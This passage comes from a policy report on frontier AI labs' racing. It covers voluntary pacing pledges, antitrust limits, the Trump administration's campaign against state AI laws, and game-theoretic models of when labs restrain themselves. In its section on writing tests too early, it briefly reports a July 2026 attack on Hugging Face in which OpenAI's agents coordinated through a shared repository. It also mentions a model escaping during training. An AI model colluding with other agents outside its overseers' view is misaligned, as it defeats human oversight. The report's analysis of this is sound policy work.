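The promises hold if cheating comes to light within ten months when $\delta = 0.9$, or within three months when $\delta = 0.7$. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Amodei calls embedded evaluators, who could shorten $k$, the key step for verifiability. A lab that expects somebody to win the race soon will care less about later months, so its $\delta$ will be lower and its rivals will have to catch it cheating sooner.

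Voluntary restraint requires more than fast detection. The labs also need to agree on what counts as slowing down, and each has to believe that the others would really retaliate or stop. One lab also has to go first, because if every lab says it will pause once the others have paused, they can all keep going even if they are sincere.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and tells the others, who pause related work too. They resume once they have analysed the danger and have adequate safeguards. Developers could run this scheme voluntarily, by mutual agreement or through a shared auditor, or a government could make it compulsory. A failed test gives developers a shared signal for when to pause, but a lab might avoid running a test that it expects its model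 to fail.

### When competitors agree to slow down

If the three leading labs agreed to slow down, they could be breaking the law. America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Customers would get better models later, and the labs might make more money in the meantime, as members of a cartel would.

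The antitrust risk depends on what the labs do together. A lab that delays its own model and invites others to follow hasn't made an agreement with them. Sharing safety test results is closer to normal industry cooperation, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even beneficial work of that kind. According to Lawfare, a coordinated pause raises the problem in its sharpest form. It is less clear how a court would treat a lab's public offer to slow down if its rivals do.

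Lawyers and companies have proposed several ways round this:

- Congress could create a safe harbour, a legal exemption for safety cooperation that meets certain conditions.
- The Department of Justice and the FTC could issue guidance saying that they will judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, and won't treat it as illegal automatically. Lawfare points out that this wouldn't need new legislation. Anthropic asked for guidance on safety coordination in *Charting a path to AI accountability*.
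- Labs could rely on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already gives some joint ventures milder treatment. Holland & Knight say it offers only partial protection. Congress wrote it for companies that do research together, so an agreement to do less research fits it badly.

Antitrust guidance would probably help with joint testing more than with a pause. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it said low bids endangered the public. The court refused to accept, even under the rule of reason, that competition itself was too dangerous. Labs that agreed to slow down would be making a very similar argument. A safe harbour passed by Congress would be much more secure than guidance, but then voluntary restraint would also need a law.

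### Companies that don't sign, or change their minds

The main objection to all these instruments is that a pledge binds only the companies that sign it, and only for as long as they want to keep it. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines aren't parties to the White House accord. The companies with the weakest safety practices have the most to lose by signing, and a company that signs may change its mind when it falls behind.

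Outsiders may also find it harder to notice a broken promise. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed his plan, so Amodei was asking the public to trust a company with a great deal of money at stake.

Defenders can reply that a pledge doesn't need to cover every company to be useful. The accord includes all three leading labs, along with Meta and xAI. If the greatest danger comes from the most capable models, the accord covers most of that danger for now. Staff, customers and the FTC can all make it unpleasant for a company to abandon its pledge. Because Congress hasn't passed a law, the alternative to a weak pledge today may be no restraint at all.

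They can also point out that a company may do only the minimum to meet a legal duty. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. To thezvi, this shows that a lab will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to. This makes him worry that labs could easily game a legal requirement, but it also suggests that a lab may be more candid when it writes for its own purposes.

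These are good reasons to want voluntary commitments but weaker reasons to do without a law, since a lab could keep its stricter promises on top of a legal minimum. Relying on pledges alone would require some confidence, based on the labs' record, that they keep their pledges when doing so is expensive. It would also be politically risky, because promises can reduce the pressure on a government to act. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. By the end of September, the White House had apparently gone "the other direction" and endorsed self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

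Amodei doesn't defend relying on pledges alone either. He writes, in a passage thezvi quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

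## The case against binding national rules

Opponents of a binding national rule make two arguments. The first is that a rule slows only the companies that obey it, so a rival state gains the lead and the world ends up less safe. The second, which would apply even if no other country built AI, is that a rule would protect the biggest companies, put the wrong tests into law and force very different firms to meet one standard.

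### A rule that only one side obeys

The competition argument is that the reasoning supporters of a law apply to labs also applies to countries. Congress has little power over Chinese developers, so an American law looks like another unilateral slowdown.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the country couldn't have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported. The economist Tyler Cowen had made the same argument in March in a Free Press column, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*. According to its summary line, putting brakes on AI is tempting for a government, but "Unfortunately, our enemies won't." Fudenberg and Koh also attribute versions of the argument that a rival will press ahead to the investor Marc Andreessen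 and to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*.

Johnson also said the companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. It's hard to hold both views, because a three-month delay reduces the United States' lead by the same amount whether the labs choose it or Congress orders it. Labs can end a voluntary slowdown as soon as a Chinese rival catches up, while a law takes much longer to repeal. But that difference supports a law that can be ended quickly at least as well as it supports having no law.

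Some people who make this argument take the lead to mean having the most capable model, while others care more about whose models the world uses. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm Andreessen co-founded, argues that whoever supplies the models other people build on can influence the norms embedded in them. It says that 80% of developers building with open-source tools already use Chinese ones. On this view, if a law discouraged American companies from publishing open-weight models, the US could lose the race even if the law didn't delay the best American model. In July 2026 a16z joined 34 other companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, in an open letter warning Washington against excessive rules, according to Tech Policy Press. The firm has a commercial interest here too, because it invests in technology start-ups, many of which would like free models to build on.

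### The campaign against state laws

The competition argument became federal policy in an executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Trump wrote that the country was in a race with adversaries for supremacy, and that to win it American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He gave three complaints about state laws:

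- Fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups.
- Some states require companies to build ideological bias into their models. His example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.
- Some states regulate beyond their own borders.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump told officials to put pressure on the states in other ways. The Attorney General had 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" laws, and had to make the states that passed them ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allowed. Other agencies had to consider tying grants to a state's AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state standards, and two presidential advisers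 had to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so none of this was opposition to national rules as such. His complaint about fifty sets of rules is a reason to have one federal rule. But federal officials could start suing states and withholding money immediately, while the national standard depended on Congress.

Two months later the White House intervened in Utah against HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, introduced by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work in sales at Google. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days and, if minors were likely to use their chatbots, publish a child protection plan. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Its heaviest duties would have applied only to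 companies earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), White House officials wrote that they were "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". They gave no reasons. The reasons in the executive order only partly apply to HB 286. The bill spared start-ups its heaviest duties, and a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't force a model to give false answers. The order's concern about many different state rules does apply, since Utah's reporting duties would have come on top of California's.

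The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group that wanted the bill, told Axios that the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it" (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). Florida's House Speaker refused to bring up an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

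On 3 March more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They pointed to the executive order's exceptions, which include child safety. The exceptions limit only what the president's advisers may propose to Congress, and don't stop the White House from lobbying against a state bill. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended HB 286 on conservative grounds, because the bill created no new agency and didn't dictate technical design. Fiefia opposed the White House on AI and still beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though many things can decide a primary. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

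### Trump on guardrails, September to November 2026

On 14 September, after Amodei called for pacing, Trump went further. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Two weeks later he told Time magazine that his guardrail was the Department of Justice and the FBI, and that regulation could put American companies out of business (Anews, *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks*, 2026).

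By November, Trump sounded more flexible. When CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he replied, "I don't mind guardrails," and seemed open to working on them with Democrats. But he objected to any regulation that would leave the country in "a deep second position" to China, where he claimed companies face no similar limits, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He named no particular guardrail, but he would apparently now accept a rule that let the country keep its lead.

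The administration has also restrained individual companies more readily than these statements suggest. Earlier in 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Boak mentions a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump boasted that his administration had stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Restraining a single lab is probably the worst way to address racing, because its American rivals carry on.

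### What the competition argument needs to be true

The claim that a national rule would make the world less safe depends on five factual claims:

1. The rule would slow American labs by a meaningful amount.
2. Chinese labs wouldn't slow down by a similar amount. They might do so because their own government regulates them, or because they learn from American models that now arrive later.
3. The difference would be big enough, compared with the American lead, to put China in front.
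4. AI would be more dangerous with China in front.
5. The United States couldn't make up the lost time in another way, such as by restricting sales of advanced chips, or avoid losing it by getting China to adopt similar rules.

The first claim depends heavily on the rule. Publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents would take up some lawyers' and engineers' time but would hardly delay a training run. A rule that made labs wait 60 to 90 days before using each more capable model to help build the next one could slow them far more, because the delay would recur with every such model. The argument is therefore much stronger against rules that slow development than against minimum safety standards. Johnson was talking about a moratorium, which is the easiest kind of rule to oppose on these grounds. It is hard to see how HB 286 could have made the United States lose its lead.

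The fourth claim is more demanding than it looks. Suppose the United States would certainly stay ahead without a rule. Let $p$ be the chance of a catastrophe in that case, $p'$ the lower chance if the labs are regulated and still ahead, and $q$ the chance if China leads. Let $s$ be the probability that the rule hands China the lead. The rule makes the world less safe only if

$$(1-s)\,p' + s\,q > p, \quad \text{which means} \quad s > \frac{p-p'}{q-p'}$$

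With made-up values of 10% for $p$, 7% for $p'$ and 20% for $q$, the rule does more harm than good if it has more than a 23% chance of giving China the lead. If $q$ is also 10%, that chance, $s$, would have to be more than 100%, which is impossible. So the rule can do more harm than good only if China's labs are more dangerous than American labs with no rule, not just more dangerous than regulated ones.

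Someone might well believe that, since "catastrophe" can include a Chinese government using AI to dominate other countries, and many Americans would put a high number on $q$ for that reason alone. Others care about national power for its own sake. In *Ben Horowitz on the Next Technology Era* (2026), Horowitz and Ulevitch describe technological leadership as critical to economic growth and global influence. If national power is the goal, losing the lead is bad whatever happens to safety, and the argument doesn't need the fourth claim. But it is then an argument about what to give up for safety, and people who make it can't also claim that the rule would make everyone less safe.

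In public, Trump and Johnson mostly assert the second and third claims and leave out the first and fourth. Altman attacked the trade-off directly in September, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" while asking the government to help with international coordination. The second claim could also be wrong if Chinese labs fear the same accidents. Fudenberg and Koh think their model, in which rivals hold back when a shared disaster is likely enough, might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies.

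### Who can afford to comply

The domestic argument starts with compliance costs, many of which don't depend on a company's size. Suppose a law costs every developer $10 million a year in audits, lawyers and paperwork. Anthropic would take in that much in a little over an hour at its October revenue rate, while a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would lose half its revenue.

Critics suspect that the big labs support regulation to protect their market share. Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for queues. The American Conservative warned that onerous rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei to a drug company that designs an approval process so costly that no generic drug can get through it. a16z describes the politics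 as "baptists and bootleggers", a phrase that comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they shut legal competitors for the day. Here the Baptists are safety advocates and the bootleggers are established companies.

Critics on the left reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, argues that the leading companies lose money on every customer and lose more with each generation of models. He sums up how a moratorium would help them: "If you can't impose switching costs, just eliminate the competition." Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, told PYMNTS how this might work in *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*. She said that training a new model costs billions of dollars, but most business customers don't need the newest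 one. A slowdown would let labs sell what they already have, and could bring regulation that hits the cheaper open-weight and Chinese models undercutting their prices. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth doesn't refute Doctorow's claim about losses, because a company can increase its revenue and still lose money.

The usual reply to the objection that binding rules would hurt start-ups is to exempt smaller companies through a size threshold, like the ones in SB 53 and HB 286. Amodei, answering critics in Silicon Valley, said that whether regulation helps incumbents or restrains them "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", according to Fortune. A threshold answers most of the objection, but a small company could one day train a dangerous model cheaply enough to escape the law.

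Thresholds do less for large developers of open-weight models. A company that runs its model on its own computers can add filters or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once a company has published the parameters, it can do neither, so it would find it harder to satisfy a regulator before release. Ben Horowitz, the other founder of a16z, worries about a handful of frontier labs dominating AI, and *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses open models as a protection against that. A law that let a government block releases could easily strengthen the closed labs, even if nobody intended that. But the risks do differ, and a rule that ignored the difference would leave a large gap. Lawmakers may have to choose between more competition and more control over the most capable models.

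Three companies came to lead the American industry while no federal law imposed safety duties on them. The cost of chips and training is probably a much bigger barrier to new companies than compliance, so defeating a safety law wouldn't do much to make the market less concentrated.

### Writing the tests too early

Lawmakers have to define what a law covers and what counts as safe using only what they know at the time. An article in Lawfare criticizes many state and federal proposals for treating AI as a static technology, with definitions that may not fit later models. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face illustrates this problem. OpenAI's agents communicated through a software repository that their test environments shared, and then worked together. If a 2023 law had required labs to question one model at a time about weapons, those tests would not have revealed the danger of agents working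 together. Companies might also have spent years perfecting their scores on the required tests.

Rules on the pace of development are even harder to write. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing would involve. Unlike most critics, he concludes that someone should work out a better version first, because he expects governments to try pacing fairly soon, after more incidents, and thinks they will otherwise "reach for a flawed version." Waiting can also produce a bad standard if Congress ends up writing it in the month after a disaster.

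Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI, like electricity, will change society over decades, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. That would give institutions time to learn. They prefer policies that make society more resilient however AI develops, and they warn that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would create single points of failure. They accept that some industries race to the bottom on safety, but want regulation designed for each industry.

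They and Amodei favor different laws mainly because they disagree about how quickly AI's risks will develop. If AI agents could take over much of the internet within a year, as Amodei fears, there isn't time to learn from each industry's mistakes. The Hugging Face attack counts somewhat against a purely sectoral approach, because it happened while a lab was testing models that no hospital, bank or other customer had adopted.

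Supporters of a common rule answer the lock-in objection partly by proposing a standard that officials can update. Congress would set the duty and the penalties, and an agency would choose the tests and revise them as models changed. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel in December that lawmakers need to define what an AI audit measures, and suggested building on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). An updatable standard solves much of the problem, but companies can lobby an agency as well as a legislature, and the agency needs staff who understand the newest models.

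The other answer is an outcome-based duty. The law would require a developer to keep its models from breaking into other people's systems, for example, and let it decide how. This avoids writing a particular test into law, and it works well for accidents that are common enough to count. But for a catastrophe that may happen once, a regulator has to judge in advance whether a company's precautions are good enough. Someone has to choose the evidence for that judgment, so the duty would still depend on tests of some kind.

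The lock-in argument also applies to preemption. At the same panel, Fiefia criticised a proposed three-year limit on state AI laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". If early rules are likely to be wrong, it makes little sense to stop states from trying different ones. Opponents of state laws can answer that differing rules are expensive, but they would then be accepting some lock-in to save money.

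### One standard for different companies

A general objection economists have to uniform standards is that companies differ in how dangerous they are and in how much precautions cost them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout uses the textbook definition of the efficient level of care, the point where a little more precaution would cost as much as it is worth to society. That point will usually differ between companies, so a single standard will require too much precaution from some and too little from others.

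A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a company that takes care $x$ produces a net benefit to society of

$$12x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,x^2$$

where $c$ measures how expensive care is for that company. The best level of care is $12/c$. If one lab has $c = 1$ and another has $c = 3$, they should choose 12 and 4, for a total benefit of 96. A law that makes both choose the same level can do no better than 6 each, which gives 72. The uniform rule loses a quarter of the possible benefit. If neither lab would take any care without a law, however, the total would be zero. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a rule can be inefficient and still be much better than nothing.

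When labs are racing, a uniform standard has an advantage that the model leaves out. If regulators set a lower standard for the lab with higher costs, that lab can release its systems sooner. Its rivals will then ask for lower standards too, and they know more about their costs than the regulator does. A single minimum is easier to check and gives the labs less to argue about. Part of its inefficiency is therefore a tradeoff for preventing labs from competing for lower standards.

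Trout prefers to vary care between companies through insurance, rather than have officials set each standard. Insurers would charge each developer according to its risk, inspect its practices and refuse cover to those that wouldn't meet their conditions. A lab that could reduce its risk cheaply would have a good reason to do so. He doesn't expect this to happen without government, so he proposes a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks that encourages a specialised insurer, or one that the developers own jointly, and bars a lab from simply insuring itself through a subsidiary. Every major developer would still be required to hold insurance, but the level of care could differ between them.

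Insurance has its own weaknesses. An insured company has less to lose from an accident, and Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers priced risks too low to win customers or settled for box-ticking. He also works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it didn't fund the article, and he doesn't argue in depth that insurance works better than licensing or direct supervision. An outcome-based duty would allow some of the same flexibility, since each lab could meet it in the cheapest way, but every lab would have to reach the same level of safety.

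### Punishing harm instead of regulating development

Opponents of binding rules on developers mostly still want AI companies to be subject to the law. Trump would rely on prosecutors. Sacks has proposed product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a defective product. The policy staff at a16z want to "regulate use, not development", so that someone who uses a model to commit fraud could be punished, but a company could train what it likes.

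Prosecution, rules about how AI is used, and lawsuits have an advantage over tests written in advance. They also avoid delaying useful products, and delay harms people too if AI helps to cure diseases. They work best when the harm is limited and traceable and the responsible company can pay for it. They are much weaker against the dangers that lead people to ask for a common rule. Careless testing may not be a crime, in which case prosecutors can't act on it. A rule about use doesn't cover an unreleased model that escapes during training, because nobody was using it. A company's limited assets weaken the threat of a lawsuit after a catastrophe, so a lab in a close race may take the risk.

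## Can competing labs restrain themselves? Models and an experiment

Supporters of voluntary restraint say labs have their own reasons to be careful. Those reasons are strong enough only if a lab loses more from the extra danger than it gains by getting ahead. Several economists and game theorists have modelled that trade-off, and two researchers paid people to play a simplified race. This research can show what would have to be true for Anthropic or OpenAI to hold back without a law, but it can't predict what they will do.

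### Two labs and one prize

This example uses invented numbers. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster at either lab destroys the prize for both. Each lab can be careful or go fast.

- If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of a disaster is 5%. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5.
- If one goes fast, it wins 80% of the time, but the chance of a disaster rises to 20%. The fast lab can expect 64 and the careful one 16.
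- If both go fast, the odds are even again, and the chance of a disaster is 35%. Each can expect 32.5.

Going fast is the better choice whatever the other lab does. It yields 64 instead of 47.5 against a careful rival, and 32.5 instead of 16 against a fast one. So both labs go fast, and each ends up 15 worse off than if both had been careful. Both take the danger seriously and count the loss of their own prize in full, but a lab that speeds up gains more by taking the prize from its rival than it loses through the added risk.

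A lab gains 16.5 by going fast, whether its rival is fast or careful. An expected penalty above 16.5 therefore makes being careful the better choice. If inspectors catch a fast lab only half the time, the fine has to be above 33.

If the penalty applies to only one lab, that lab will be careful and the other will go fast. The bound lab's expected payoff falls from 32.5 to 16, while its rival's rises to 64. The chance of a disaster falls from 35% to 20%, half as much as it would under a rule binding both labs. So the public still gains from a rule that binds only one lab, but that lab has a strong reason to fight it.

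### When the danger is high enough

Now suppose the technology is more dangerous. The chance of a disaster is 45% if one lab goes fast and 60% if both do, and everything else stays the same. Going fast against a careful rival now brings 44, less than the 47.5 from being careful. But against a fast rival it still brings 20, compared with 11 for being careful. If both labs are careful, or both go fast, neither gains by changing its behaviour alone, so both outcomes are equilibria. This is the assurance game from earlier in the report.

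If $p$ is the chance that the rival will be careful, a lab does better by being careful when

$$47.5p + 11(1-p) > 44p + 20(1-p), \quad \text{which means} \quad p > 0.72$$

A lab would have to be 72% sure that its rival would be careful before choosing to be careful itself, even though both labs' expected payoffs are more than twice as high when both are careful as when both are fast. Inspectors who could vouch for each lab might provide enough assurance. An expected penalty above 9, smaller than the one needed before, would also work because it would remove a lab's reason to match a fast rival.

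In the final case, the chance of a disaster rises to 85% if both labs go fast and stays at 45% if only one does. A lab with a fast rival now gets 7.5 by going fast too and 11 by being careful. Being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the labs don't need a law to make them careful.

| Disaster if one is fast | Disaster if both are fast | Best reply to a careful rival | Best reply to a fast rival | Equilibria |
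|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | Fast (64 against 47.5) | Fast (32.5 against 16) | Both fast |
| 45% | 60% | Careful (47.5 against 44) | Fast (20 against 11) | Both careful, or both fast |
| 45% | 85% | Careful (47.5 against 44) | Careful (11 against 7.5) | Both careful |

Self-interest restrains the labs only when the danger is extreme. A 35% chance of disaster doesn't stop these two labs from racing, although hardly anyone outside them would accept that risk. The payoffs also exclude harm to other people.

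### When regulation helps and when it over-regulates

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Gan credits it with showing how the value of finishing first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Developers in the model make one decision and stick to it, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, so a lab can't respond to what its rival does.

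*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers earn a little in each of many rounds and the first to finish wins a large prize. A careful developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. A careless one avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, $s$, but has a probability $p_r$ of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning the most.

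Suppose the race is short, so that the prize is worth far more than the earnings along the way. Two careless developers finish $s$ times sooner than two careful ones. Their average earnings per round are therefore $s$ times as high, before allowing for setbacks. Careful developers do better as a group when

$$1 > (1-p_r)\,s, \quad \text{which means} \quad p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s}$$

But when a careless developer meets a careful one, it takes the whole prize. Because of this, careful behaviour is the more likely of the two to take over only if $p_r > 1 - 1/(3s)$. If carelessness makes a developer 50% faster, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%, and they divide races into three zones:

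- Below 33%, the developers as a group do better by taking risks, and a rule that stops them makes them worse off.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better by being careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. Here regulation helps.
- Above 78%, they become careful without being told to.

Han and colleagues also added developers who start out careful and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy often sustains cooperation in other repeated games, but in a short race it doesn't change either threshold. The careless developer's head start from the first round is enough to win the prize, so retaliation comes too late. If the race really is short, this weakens the case for "we will if they do" promises.

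Adding developers makes matters worse, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer who then wins. In short races with many developers, there are no longer any conditions under which they all voluntarily become careful.

In very long races, everyday earnings matter more than the prize, and careful behaviour usually prevails. The danger in these races is too much caution, and in some cases where the risk is fairly low, less monitoring would leave the developers better off. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers need to know roughly how long the race will be before they regulate it.

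Their warning about over-regulation has a serious limit, because they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings. A setback hurts only the careless developer in the main version of the model, and the other racers too in another version, but neither version counts harm to the public. A 30% chance of failure might be a reasonable gamble for a company if failure means a product that flops, but it is a very different matter if failure means an AI system that nobody can control.

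Competitors can also try to discipline one another. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models careful developers who can give up some of their own speed to slow down a careless rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. They can instead speed up careful rivals by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishment severe enough to stop the careless developer makes careful behaviour win out throughout the middle zone, but in the version where the punisher loses as much speed as the offender, it stops the punisher too. Punishment can also hold back useful innovation, a problem that rewards avoid. Rewarding careful labs with extra speed makes sense if the danger comes from carelessness, but would backfire if it comes from the pace of progress itself.

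### Two firms that can see each other

The model by Fudenberg and Koh is closer to the current debate about pacing. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1, and can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

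A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ as its own capabilities improve and shrink at rate $\beta$ as its rival's do, with $\alpha$ greater than $\beta$. The effective hazard, $\lambda$, is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing risk. If firms base their decisions only on current capabilities and safety, there are three regions:

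- When $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- When $\lambda$ lies between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, the firms may either race or pace.
- When $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and an all-out race isn't.

For example, if $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm gives up less growth by staying within the threshold. But if profits depend more on having the best model, $\alpha$ is higher and the technology has to be more dangerous before the firms hold back.

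Fudenberg and Koh show that in the low-hazard region, firms that discount future profits heavily enough and start level at the safety threshold will race in every equilibrium. Even cleverer threats, such as promising to punish any cheating for years, won't prevent this.

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader considers whether to slow down while its rival races regardless. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, and racing is worth 0.3448. Racing is worth only about 1.5% more, but a profit-maximising firm would still race.

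In this model, the follower always goes at full speed until it catches up, and only the leader decides whether to wait. Pacing would therefore require the leading lab to let its lead disappear without starting to race again in response. The leader will wait only if capabilities aren't too far ahead of safety. Once the gap is large enough, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long and exposes the firm to so much risk that it would rather keep its lead. This is a reason to start early, since firms that are willing to restrain themselves at one point may no longer be willing a few years later.

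In the analysis so far, firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's capabilities stay hidden until it deploys a model, after a lag of length $L$. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival can respond. If safety advances at half of top speed ($g = 1/2$) and the lag is six months, the firm that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of development at full speed.

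When the hazard is low, the firms can't sustain pacing at any lag, and when it is high enough, they can sustain it at every lag. In between, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough, provided that the risk can't rise beyond a certain limit. This gives some formal support to Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, who could tell other labs about a breach before a model's release. But evaluators make the difference only in the middle range, and better information won't stop labs that would rather race even when they can see everything.

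In this model, as in the invented example, the only cost of a disaster is the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about wider losses would find it easier to pace. They also assume that safety improves at a rate nobody can change. This makes speed easier to study, but it means that no firm can get ahead by neglecting safety research, one of the main things people fear from racing.

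### Three labs, racing for 18 months

Gan models a race among three labs that begins with an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety and chooses how much to put into capability research. When the labs race, they each put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a common rule set that share at the level best for the labs jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 5.8%.

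This rule is very strict. Capability research would get just 0.06% of the labs' computing power, so progress would depend largely on growth in their total computing power. A rule that could delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe, which is much lower than 75% but still far above 5.8%. This second rule is a better guide to what most legislators might accept.

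Delay helps in the model because researchers use the time to learn about safety. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If researchers learned nothing, a slower pace would only add months of exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. The 69-month result therefore depends on the assumption that extra time would produce useful safety research.

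The labs race because each one demands a very large safety benefit before it will accept another month's delay. Let $N$ be the number of labs, $r$ the monthly rate at which they discount the future, and $\pi$ the share of the final value that goes to the winner alone. Let $\kappa$ measure how much a head start improves a lab's odds. A racing lab will accept another month only if this reduces the total hazard, added up over the whole period, by at least

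$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

With three labs, $r = 0.25\%$, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, a lab deciding alone would accept a month's delay only for a reduction in danger of about 8.3%. The first term is 0.75%, because a lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The other 7.5% comes from the fear of losing the prize. Under a common rule, no lab loses ground by waiting and the labs together count all the danger, so they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

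In the contest for the prize, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four or five. This casts some doubt on the hope that more competition would make AI safer, though the number of labs matters less if they aren't competing for one big prize.

### What one lab can do by slowing down

Gan also calculates what happens when one of the three labs slows down and the other two respond as they like. Without any restraint, the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

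| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if one lab slows | Catastrophe if all three slow | Part of the full reduction that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

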